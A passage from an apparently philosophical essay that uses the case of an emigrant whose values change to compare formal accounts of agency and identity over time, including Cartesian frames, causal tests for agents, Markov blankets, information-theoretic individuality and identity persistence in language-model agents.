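| Always 0 | 000 | 010 | 100 | 110 |
| Copies Zoe | 000 | 011 | 100 | 111 |
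| Copies his own first digit | 000 | 010 | 101 | 111 |
| Copies Zoe after a 0, writes 1 after a 1 | 000 | 011 | 101 | 111 |

Yosef has twice as many rows after giving up the choice of the first digit, because he now needs a plan for both of its values. In the first table, a Yosef who begins with 0 never needs a plan for having begun with 1, so two policies that differ only in that plan give the same row. He has less control despite the extra rows, since no row now guarantees that the number begins with 1. But he now observes Zoe's digit in the strict sense, because he has a row for every way of responding to it.

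Yosef's first digit is now in the column headings beside Zoe's. He can respond to it but can't change it. Nothing in the table marks it as his, so the table would be exactly the same if Zoe had written both of the first two digits.

Externalising more and more of the history gives a series of agents, each of which runs from some moment to the end.

| Yosef from this moment on | Possible agents | Digits he controls | Digits he observes |
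|---|---|---|---|
| The start | 8 | First and third | None |
| After the first digit | 16 | Third | First and second |
| After the second digit | 16 | Third | First and second |
| After the third digit | 1 | None | All |

The two middle rows agree because Yosef makes no choice between those moments. Garrabrant proves the general pattern that, as time passes, what an agent controls never grows and what it observes never shrinks. By the end of the process, the agent can take account of everything but can no longer affect any of it.

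Each of these agents includes everything Yosef has yet to do, so none of them is a time-slice. A slice is the part that one agent in the series includes and the next does not. The slice that writes the first digit has two rows, 0 and 1. Its columns combine Zoe's four policies with the later Yosef's sixteen, giving 64 columns, of which 16 are different. For a slice, Yosef's own future is therefore part of the environment, just as Zoe is. Garrabrant considers the agents that include Yosef's future more natural than the slices. That suits Bratman's planners better than Hedden's momentary subjects, but it is a preference about how to draw tables and doesn't show that either philosopher is right.

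### Ana without her preferences

If only Ana's choices affect the result, her first table has one column and three rows: one for staying, one for leaving and returning, and one for leaving and not returning. Externalising her decision to leave gives the table for Ana after that decision.

| | She stayed at home | She went |
|---|---|---|
| Return if abroad | Stay at home | Go and return |
| Remain if abroad | Stay at home | Go and remain |

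Swapping this table's rows and columns gives the table for today's Ana, who chooses whether to go and whose environment includes what she would do abroad. Each Ana's choice is therefore part of the other's environment.

Using the table with three rows already treats going and returning as one agent's choices, because one row presents doing both as a plan that agent can simply pick. A sophisticated Ana doesn't believe she can pick that plan, because she expects to remain.

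A commitment instead deletes rows from the table. If Ana accepts the visa she can't renew, she loses the row for going and remaining. Garrabrant and colleagues call the agent who has made a commitment a subagent of the agent she was before, and they also call a player a subagent of her team. They prove that every subagent in their sense can be reached by making a commitment and then externalising something. The definition is so general that it can't distinguish a person's later self from a member of her team.

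The framework's largest gap is that it doesn't include preferences. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability and utility to future work, though they expect utility to be easier to add. They sometimes put numbers in the cells to show how much an agent likes each outcome. For Ana, we could replace the three lives with 6, 8 and 4, or with 3, 5 and 9. But nothing in the framework assigns the first set to today's Ana and the second to Ana abroad, so a modeller would have to add that. Without it, Cartesian frames can divide Ana in time but can't show that her earlier and later selves disagree, because the table is the same whether or not her values change.

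### A causal test for agents

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent under this definition, because it would set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe is not an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

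In their simplest example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go 75 per cent of the time and on the opposite side otherwise. There is cheese on the right 90 per cent of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse goes right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If an investigator moves the cheese so that it is on the right only 10 per cent of the time, going right succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. A mouse that has learned of the change, perhaps over many trials, will go left.

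To represent this, Kenton and colleagues pair every ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is the slipperiness of the ice, and the mechanism for getting the cheese is where the cheese tends to be. The mechanism for a decision is the agent's decision rule. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also uses mechanism variables to compare decision theories, including updateless ones.

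The investigator changes one mechanism at a time, holding the others fixed, and sees whether the mouse's rule changes. The rule responds to both the cheese and the ice, since a mouse that usually slipped the wrong way would do better to aim left. But the mouse adapts to the ice only because its position affects whether it gets the cheese, and it would stop adapting if that were no longer true.

Kenton and colleagues use this difference to find out what an agent ultimately wants. A link from the mechanism of some variable to a decision rule is "terminal" if it meets two conditions:

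1. The decision rule still responds after the investigator has cut all the variable's effects on other things.
2. The decision rule stops responding once she has cut all the effects of the decision itself.

The link from the cheese is terminal, but the link from the ice isn't. The rule for finding agents uses terminal links. A variable is a decision if a terminal link leads to its mechanism, and a goal if one leads from its mechanism. Decisions and goals belong to the same agent if a chain of terminal links connects them, whichever way the links point.

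Kenton and colleagues apply the rule to a learning agent that makes two decisions in sequence, either of which a human may override. Both decisions respond to the same final goal, so the rule assigns them to one agent, without anyone having to say beforehand that the earlier and later decision-makers are the same.

### One Ana or two

Ana also makes two decisions, whether to leave and whether to return. Suppose there are two goals, the present score and the later score. The present score is how good her life is by the values she has today, and the later score is how good it is by the values she would have abroad. Both decisions affect both scores. An investigator can change either score for any of the three lives, and Ana learns of each change in time to act on it.

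In the simplest case, today's Ana cares only about the present score and Ana abroad cares only about the later one. The terminal links are

present score → leaving

later score → returning

No chain connects these two links, so the rule finds two agents.

One might object that a sophisticated Ana does respond to the later score. Suppose the investigator raises the later score for the round trip from 5 to 10. Ana abroad would then come home, because remaining abroad scores only 9. Today's Ana foresees this and goes, since the round trip is worth 8 to her and staying home is worth 6.

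But today's Ana responds only because Ana abroad does. If the investigator holds the later decision rule fixed at remaining, as the test requires, today's Ana ignores the change. The direct link from the later decision rule to the earlier one isn't terminal, because today's Ana would stop caring what she did abroad if it no longer affected the present score. A lender responds to a borrower's habits in the same way. It seems right that predicting someone well doesn't make two people one agent.

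Now suppose that today's Ana also cares about the later score for its own sake and gives the two scores equal weight. We hold the later rule fixed at remaining. Going is then worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 9 = 6.5 to her, and staying is worth 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 3 = 4.5, so she goes. (The 3 counts here because the later score needs a value for every life, including one in which nobody holds the later values.) If the investigator lowers the later score for remaining from 9 to 4, going is worth only 4, and she stays. Her rule has responded to the later score although everything else was fixed. The links are now

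present score → leaving ← later score → returning

A single chain connects everything, so there is one agent under the rule. Ana's body, memories and intentions are the same as in the simplest case. The only difference is what today's Ana cares about.

Ana also counts as one agent if she accepts the visa she can't renew. Kenton and colleagues discuss a thermostat whose heater has been altered to cool the room. The thermostat behaves as before, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it passes the test. Ana's forced return is similar, because the woman abroad has no say in it, but today's Ana would have chosen another visa if remaining had served her present values better. Leaving and returning both respond to the present score, and both belong to today's Ana.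 A resolute Ana who came home without being forced would produce the same links, so the test doesn't distinguish between keeping a plan and having no way out of it.

### Caring about someone else's goal

By the same reasoning, a mother who cares about her adult daughter's career for its own sake would be one agent with her daughter, who also cares about it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that when a robot helps a human and has exactly the human's goal, their rule wrongly assigns all the decisions to a single agent. They hope that a later version will tell such agents apart, perhaps by considering how each agent's decision rules depend on one another.

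The proof that the rule works excludes such cases by assumption. It requires every connected group of decisions and goals to be exactly one agent, so separate agents can't share a goal. It also requires each agent to choose optimally at every decision, where an agent's utility is the sum of its goals.

These assumptions cause trouble for the Ana who cares about both scores. If she and Ana abroad are two agents, they share the later score, and the proof doesn't apply. If they are one agent, both decisions should serve both goals. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent's decision has a terminal link from each of its goals that the decision can affect without going through another of its goals. Returning affects the present score, which is 8 if she returns and 4 if she remains. There should therefore be one more link:

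present score → returning

The investigator can test for this link by making returning and remaining equally good by the later values, varying the present score and watching what Ana abroad does. If the present score doesn't affect her choice even then, the link is missing, and neither description satisfies the assumptions. The rule still gives the answer "one agent", but the proof no longer supports that answer.

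The two Anas might still disagree even with the extra link. When each Ana gave the other's values some weight but her own more, as Pettigrew allows, today's Ana wanted to return and Ana abroad still wanted to remain. All four links are present in that case, so they count as one agent under the rule. But the two decisions weight the scores differently, so no single sum explains both. The links don't capture this difference because they show only which goals a decision responds to, not how much weight each goal gets.

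The investigator could instead add an overall score for each Ana that weights the two original scores as that Ana does. Each decision then has a terminal link from just one overall score, and the original scores become means to the overall scores. The rule now finds two agents. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a goal depends on which variables the investigator includes. If she leaves a goal out, whatever directly affects it counts as a goal instead.

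Adding overall scores would also separate the mother from her daughter, but by treating the daughter's career as a means to a high score for the mother. A mother who cares about her daughter's career for its own sake would say that this gets her motives wrong. An investigator who uses this test must therefore either merge people who care about each other or describe their care as a means to something else. Both options are unattractive, and the choice is especially awkward when someone is choosing for a future self. The more sincerely today's Ana adopts the later Ana's goals, the more easily the test counts them as one agent, although she could adopt a friend's goals just as sincerely.

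### Two agents that behave as one

Even if the test finds two agents, it may be accurate to describe them together as one. Kenton and colleagues consider a learning program with two parts. A "critic" predicts the reward for each action, and an "actor" takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic aims for accurate predictions and the actor for high ones, so the test finds two agents, neither of which aims at the reward itself. The program as a whole still behaves as if it aims at the reward.

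In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) allow a modeller to treat a group as a single agent if the single-agent model still gives the right results whenever someone intervenes on the detailed model of the group. They prove that a model with one reward-maximising agent meets this condition for a simple program that makes only one choice of action.

The two Anas are harder to describe as one agent. If each pursues only her own score, Ana stays at home. A single agent who chose among all three lives by some weighting of the two scores would never stay, because the round trip scores higher on both. To describe the pair as one agent, a modeller would have to drop the round trip from the options or invent a goal that neither Ana has. Jørgensen and colleagues note that an invented goal is always available, since anything can count as an agent indifferent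 between all outcomes. That description fits any choice, so it is never wrong but doesn't help predict what Ana will do.

Their model also treats a goal as a function of what happens, rather than as a separate variable. An investigator proposes a function and checks whether a decision responds rationally to it. Goals drawn as separate variables can be related by logic rather than by cause, which causal graphs don't handle well. This happens, for example, when one agent wants more bicycles in the world and another wants fewer. Ana's two scores have a similar problem, because both rate the same life.

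How a group settles its disagreements can affect whether it behaves like one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, who voted on how much their countries should pollute. They then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the results by treating each country as an agent. They compared these predictions with a forecast that repeated the result from before the change.

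| How a country decides | Error compared with the simple forecast |
|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism | 95.0% lower |
| The median vote wins | 88.6% lower |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 9.3% higher |

The comparison is a little unfair to the last method, which randomness makes hard to predict anyway. But the comparison still bears on Pettigrew's description of a person as a corporate entity. How well that description predicts what someone does will depend on how her selves reach decisions, and it may not fit two selves who each decide alone when their turn comes.

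### The five questions

| | Cartesian frames | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Whoever the modeller puts in the rows | Any system whose decision rule adapts to the effects of its actions |
| Who carries the choice out? | The agent from that moment on, with earlier choices in its environment | Whichever agent makes the later decision |
| Who lives with the result? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
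| Whose preferences score it? | Nobody's | Those of each agent, as its terminal links reveal them |
| What decides whether these are one agent? | The modeller, by drawing the first table | Chains of terminal links between decisions and goals |

In the causal test, a later self who makes no decisions is at most part of another agent's goal. Suppose someone saves for the pensioner she will become, who will be too ill to decide anything. The saver is the only agent in the graph. If she cares about the pensioner's comfort, that comfort is one of her goals. If she doesn't, it is only an effect of her decisions, and no terminal link leads from it.

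## Boundaries found by statistics or set by an observer

The causal test leaves out a pensioner who is too ill to choose. Another approach uses measurements of many small parts to find groups that form a distinct thing, whether or not that thing decides anything.

### Markov blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket as a tool for statistical inference. Let z stand for the variables inside a system and s for those outside it. A third set of variables, b, is a Markov blanket if

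p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

In words, once an investigator knows b, learning about the outside tells her nothing more about the inside, and the reverse.

Suppose Ana is indoors during a storm. She is more likely to worry about the roof when it rains, so her thoughts depend on the weather. But an investigator who knew everything that reached her senses and everything she did would learn nothing more about her thoughts from a weather report, so her senses and actions form a Markov blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* describes the boundary of a living thing in this way, with "sensory" and "active" states between the inside and the outside.

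The definition also applies to time. Suppose Ana's state each year depends only on her state and her surroundings the year before. Ana in 2035 then has a blanket, which consists of whatever directly affects her, whatever she directly affects, and the other direct causes of what she affects. Ana from 2030 to 2035 has one too. Hedden's time-slices and Dietz's five-year subpersons therefore both have blankets, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

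### Boundaries that move

Researchers have usually drawn a blanket around a fixed set of parts. This fails for a flame moving along a fuse, because the piece of fuse now burning will soon be ash and the flame will be somewhere else. It also fails for a person like Ana, whose body keeps exchanging matter with its surroundings. A boundary tied to today's molecules would soon enclose very little of her.

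Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that fixed Markov blankets are also too easy to find, since any stretch of unburnt fuse has one. Their method lets the boundary move.

1. The data are repeated measurements of many small elements, such as the temperature, fuel and oxidiser at each point along a fuse.
2. At each moment, a program labels every element as inside an object, on its boundary or in the environment. An element can change its label, but it can't go from inside to environment without first being on the boundary.
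3. A few hidden variables summarise the elements with each label. The variables for the inside and the environment can affect each other only through those for the boundary.
4. The program alternates between improving the labels and improving the summaries. It favours labels that describe the whole system simply.

Beck and Ramstead tried this on four simulations.

| Simulation | What the program labelled as an object |
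|---|---|
| Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that knock into one another | Usually the swinging balls, whichever side they were on |
| A burning fuse | The flame, until it went out |
| The Lorenz attractor, a point that moves chaotically around two centres | The point when it was near one centre, but not when it was near the other |
| Particles that form a cell | Five objects, including two stages of the membrane and two of the nucleus |

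For the cradle, the program also often found a second solution, in which the still balls were the boundary, a ball swinging on one side was the object, and a ball swinging on the other side was the environment. The same motion can therefore count as one thing that moves from side to side or as two things that move alternately.

The Lorenz attractor is closest to Ana's case, because nothing is replaced and only the pattern of movement changes. Beck and Ramstead suggest we could see the point as a single object that "changes identity" when it crosses over. The cell's membrane likewise got a new label after it grew rotating tails.

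One criterion for whether two things are of the same type depends only on their boundaries, not on what happens inside them. Two things are weakly equivalent if their boundaries spend the same share of time in each state, and strongly equivalent if the whole sequence of boundary states has the same statistics. A lamp that switches on or off every second and one that does so every hour are both lit half the time, so they are weakly but not strongly equivalent.

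This criterion can detect Ana's change of values. If she gets the same job offer from home before and after the change, she will accept it the first time and refuse it the second, so the pattern at her boundary differs. But boundary statistics also depend on how her surroundings affect her. If Ana moved abroad and kept all her old values, her type could still change, and the criterion alone wouldn't show whether her values had changed.

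Being of the same type doesn't make two things one agent either. Two robots from one production line are of the same type, while a child and the adult she becomes probably aren't. The method could track Ana's body as one object and detect a change in its type, which is roughly what her old friend meant by saying she had become a different person.

### Whether the blanket is in the world

Beck and Ramstead think good labels help people predict and summarise what they observe, but don't think the labels have any metaphysical significance. Other researchers have used Markov blankets to argue about where minds and living things really end. Many of them work with the free energy principle, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston that aims to explain how living things maintain themselves.

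Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, object that these arguments confuse features of a model with features of the world. They call blankets in a scientist's model "Pearl blankets" and supposed boundaries in the world "Friston blankets". The success of statistical models supports the use of Pearl blankets, but it doesn't show that any Friston blankets exist. Conclusions about real boundaries require added philosophical premises, and Bruineberg and colleagues argue that the conclusions then depend mostly on those premises.

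The objection seems right, and Ana's case illustrates it. A modeller can find a Markov blanket around a year of her life by using one variable for each year, or around her family by using one variable for each household, without discovering in either case where Ana ends.

Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* that the distinction is too sharp and that there is a continuum between the two readings. That may well be true, but a claim about Ana's real boundary would lie at the far end of the continuum and still need the extra premises.

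Another reply, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022), starts from the fact that someone who acts on the world has to work out which changes she caused. To do this, she needs some picture of her own boundary, which suggests that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". On this view, Ana would be one of the people who draw her boundary.

### Individuals as carriers of information

Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a way to find individuals that doesn't rely on membranes or reproduction, so that it could also apply to ant colonies, microbial mats and cultures. They propose that an individual is whatever carries information about itself from its past into its future. Their main measure is

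A* = I(S_next; S_now) = H(S_next) − H(S_next given S_now)

S is the state of the system. H is uncertainty in bits, so a fair coin toss has an H of 1. A* is the number of bits by which knowing the present state reduces uncertainty about the next one. Two further measures take account of the state of the surroundings, E:

A = I(S_next; S_now given E_now)

nC = I(S_next; E_now given S_now)

A measures the information that the system's present state adds once the surroundings are known, and nC measures the information that the surroundings add once the system is known.

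In a small example, the only attitude considered is whether each person in a large group prefers her old country or a new one. Half the group holds each preference, and half lives in each country. The scores depend on what determines next year's attitude.

| Next year's attitude | A* | A | nC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the same as this year's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Is the opposite of this year's | 1 | 1 | 0 |
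| Matches where the person lives now, and people move at random | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Matches where the person lives now, and nobody moves (after the first year) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Is the same for people in the old country and the opposite for people in the new one, and people move at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |

An attitude that reverses every year scores as high on this measure as one that never changes, because in both cases this year's attitude predicts next year's exactly. Ana knows in advance how emigrating will change her values, so even a complete change needn't lower her score, though an unpredictable change would.

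In the fourth row, people take their attitude entirely from the country they live in. They score 1 on A*, as someone with firm convictions would, and only A distinguishes the two. Pettigrew cites research suggesting that emigrants' values move towards those of the society they join. If so, some of Ana's apparent constancy at home may have come from never having moved.

The result also depends on the timescale. If people have a 0.9 probability of keeping their attitude each year and otherwise reverse it, A* is 0.53 bits from one year to the next but less than 0.01 bits over ten years. This resembles Parfit's distinction between continuity and connectedness, since each yearly link is fairly strong but the direct link across a decade is almost gone. Krakauer and colleagues agree that the choice of timescale matters and hope that a future algorithm will help determine it.

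They also acknowledge that their measures don't locate a boundary. Ten variables can be divided into a system and its surroundings in 1,022 ways, by the formula 2ⁿ − 2 in *A coarse-graining account of individuality*. Neither A* nor A ever falls when the system grows. If we add a neighbour's eye colour to Ana's fixed attitude, and the two possible colours are equally common, A* rises from 1 to 2, although nobody thinks that Ana and her neighbour's eyes are one individual.

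*Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* uses a stricter rule. A group of species is an individual if it predicts its own future better than any part of it does, and if adding anything makes the prediction worse. Such a rule needs a score other than plain A* or A, such as one that penalizes size.

Ana's body and memories persist and carry much information forward, so she would probably count as one individual before and after the move. Her values are only a few variables among many, and the measure gives them no special importance.

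### Gradual replacement and division

These measures need probabilities, but Ana has only one life. They also compare a fixed set of variables from one step to the next. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, avoids both features in a theory for cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. A later region continues an earlier one if a chain of steps connects them and meets two conditions:

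1. At each step, a short computer program could work out the new contents from the old and the old from the new.
2. If someone had altered the earlier region, the later one would show what the alteration was.

A region can remain one individual even if everything in it eventually changes, provided that little changes at each step. By the same rule, Ana would remain one individual if her values shifted gradually. If they changed overnight, whether she was still the same individual would depend on how large a change the investigator allowed in one step.

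The second condition separates exact copies. In Parfit's division case, a change to the patient before the operation would have affected both Lefty and Righty, but a change to Lefty afterwards doesn't affect Righty, so one individual has become two. Doubrovinski considers a ship that one person repairs plank by plank while another reassembles the old planks, and holds that there is no further answer to which of the two later ships is the original. Parfit would presumably say the same about Lefty and Righty.

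### Whether being an agent depends on the observer

In each of these methods, someone has to choose the variables, the timescale or how much change to allow. Abel and colleagues argue that no account of agency can avoid such choices.

1. A system is an agent only if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them.
2. An observer can draw the boundary of nearly any agent in several plausible ways. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person with a stick, which can count as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
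3. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causal variables the observer includes.
4. An observer can find a goal in anything, even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees. She therefore needs a principle for telling which goals are meaningful.
5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in its behaviour count.
6. So whether a system is an agent depends on these four choices, which together make up a "reference frame".

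Abel and colleagues call the choices arbitrary, but their premises support only the claim that observers have more than one option. Some options may be better than others. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, for instance, would treat something as an agent when that helps explain it. Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, and their argument is philosophical, not a formal proof.

Their examples concern boundaries in space or between parts of a program, but the argument extends easily to time. One observer could draw a boundary around Ana's whole life, as the standard model of an agent allows. Another could treat her move as the point where one agent ends and a second begins. Both observers could describe all the same events.

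Whether the two Anas are one agent would then be partly a matter of convention, but some facts about her decision would not be. Whether a train passenger is moving depends on whether we measure from the train or the platform, yet she reaches the next town either way. Similarly, Ana abroad will refuse to return whichever frame an observer prefers, and today's Ana still ranks that outcome last.

If the frame is a free choice, it also can't determine what Ana should do. Otherwise a saver could excuse herself from paying into a pension by adopting a frame in which the pensioner is someone else. Any reason to save or not to save would have to come from something that doesn't vary with the frame, such as how the saver and the pensioner are connected or how the pensioner will fare. Korsgaard and Rovane could add that a commitment differs from an observer's frame, because committing herself to leading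 one life changes what Ana will do in a way that a friend's redescription of her as two agents does not.

### Having every part of an identity at once

A person might have all the parts of an identity over some period without ever having them all at once. Perrier and Bennett (2026), in *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, study this in software agents that combine a language model with stored instructions, memory and tools. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the agent's name, role and rules can guide a decision only if they are in the model's input at the time.

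They treat an identity as a list of such ingredients and look at a window of several steps. "Occurrence" means that each ingredient is active at some step in the window. "Co-instantiation" means that all of them are active at the same step. If ◇ stands for "at some step in the window", then

◇(p and q) implies ◇p and ◇q

but the reverse doesn't hold. An agent might have its name in its input at the first step, its role at the second and its privacy rule at the third. If someone asks about each in turn, it can answer correctly every time, yet it never makes a decision with all three in view.

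Perrier and Bennett define two scores for persistence. Weak persistence is the share of time windows in which every ingredient is active at some point, and strong persistence is the share in which all the ingredients are active at the same step. If one of two ingredients is active only at even steps and the other only at odd steps, two-step windows give a weak score of 1 and a strong score of 0.

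The distinction fits Ana's round trip well. To come home because she wants to, she must have Ana's body and memories, prefer to return, and be abroad.

| | Has Ana's body and memories | Prefers to return | Is abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| The year before the move | Yes | Yes | No |
| The year after the move | Yes | No | Yes |

Ana has each of the three things her plan requires at some point in the two years, but never all three in the same year. A biographer who checked only that each had been present might wrongly conclude that she could have carried out the plan.

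This formalism detects Ana's change of values only because we put a preference on the list. If the list contains only her body and memories, she has the whole identity in both years and counts as one agent by the stricter standard. If it also contains her old values, she no longer has the whole identity after the move. Perrier and Bennett require the evaluator to fix the list beforehand, so we can use the formalism to check a view about what makes Ana the same agent, but not to arrive at one.

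An earlier paper, *Agent Identity Evals* (Perrier and Bennett, 2025), works in the opposite direction, by finding which attributes last. It defines an agent's identity as the set of attributes that stay within some tolerance over a chosen period. Suppose the attributes are Ana's scores for her three possible lives. If she goes, her scores for staying at home and for returning each fall by 3, and her score for remaining rises by 5. With a tolerance of 5, all three scores belong to her identity. With a tolerance of 3, only the scores for staying at home and returning do, and with a tolerance of 2, none does. Even if her values drop out of her identity, her body and memories can remain in it, so she doesn't have to become someone else.

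### The five questions

| | Beck and Ramstead | Krakauer and colleagues | Abel and colleagues | Perrier and Bennett (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Whatever the frame treats as the source of the action | The software agent at the present step |
| Who carries the choice out? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Depends on where the frame puts the boundary | The software agent at later steps |
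| Who lives with the result? | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular | Nobody in particular |
| Whose preferences score it? | Nobody's | Nobody's | Those of whatever the frame treats as having goals | Nobody's, though the list can include goals |
| What decides whether these are one agent? | The labels that describe the data most simply | How well the past predicts the future, for a chosen system and timescale | The observer's frame | The chosen list and window |

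The two statistical methods can count the pensioner as an individual even when she is too ill to decide anything, because they require only that something persists. But Beck and Ramstead's method counts a flame as an individual for the same reason, so being an individual in this sense doesn't give anyone a reason to save for her.
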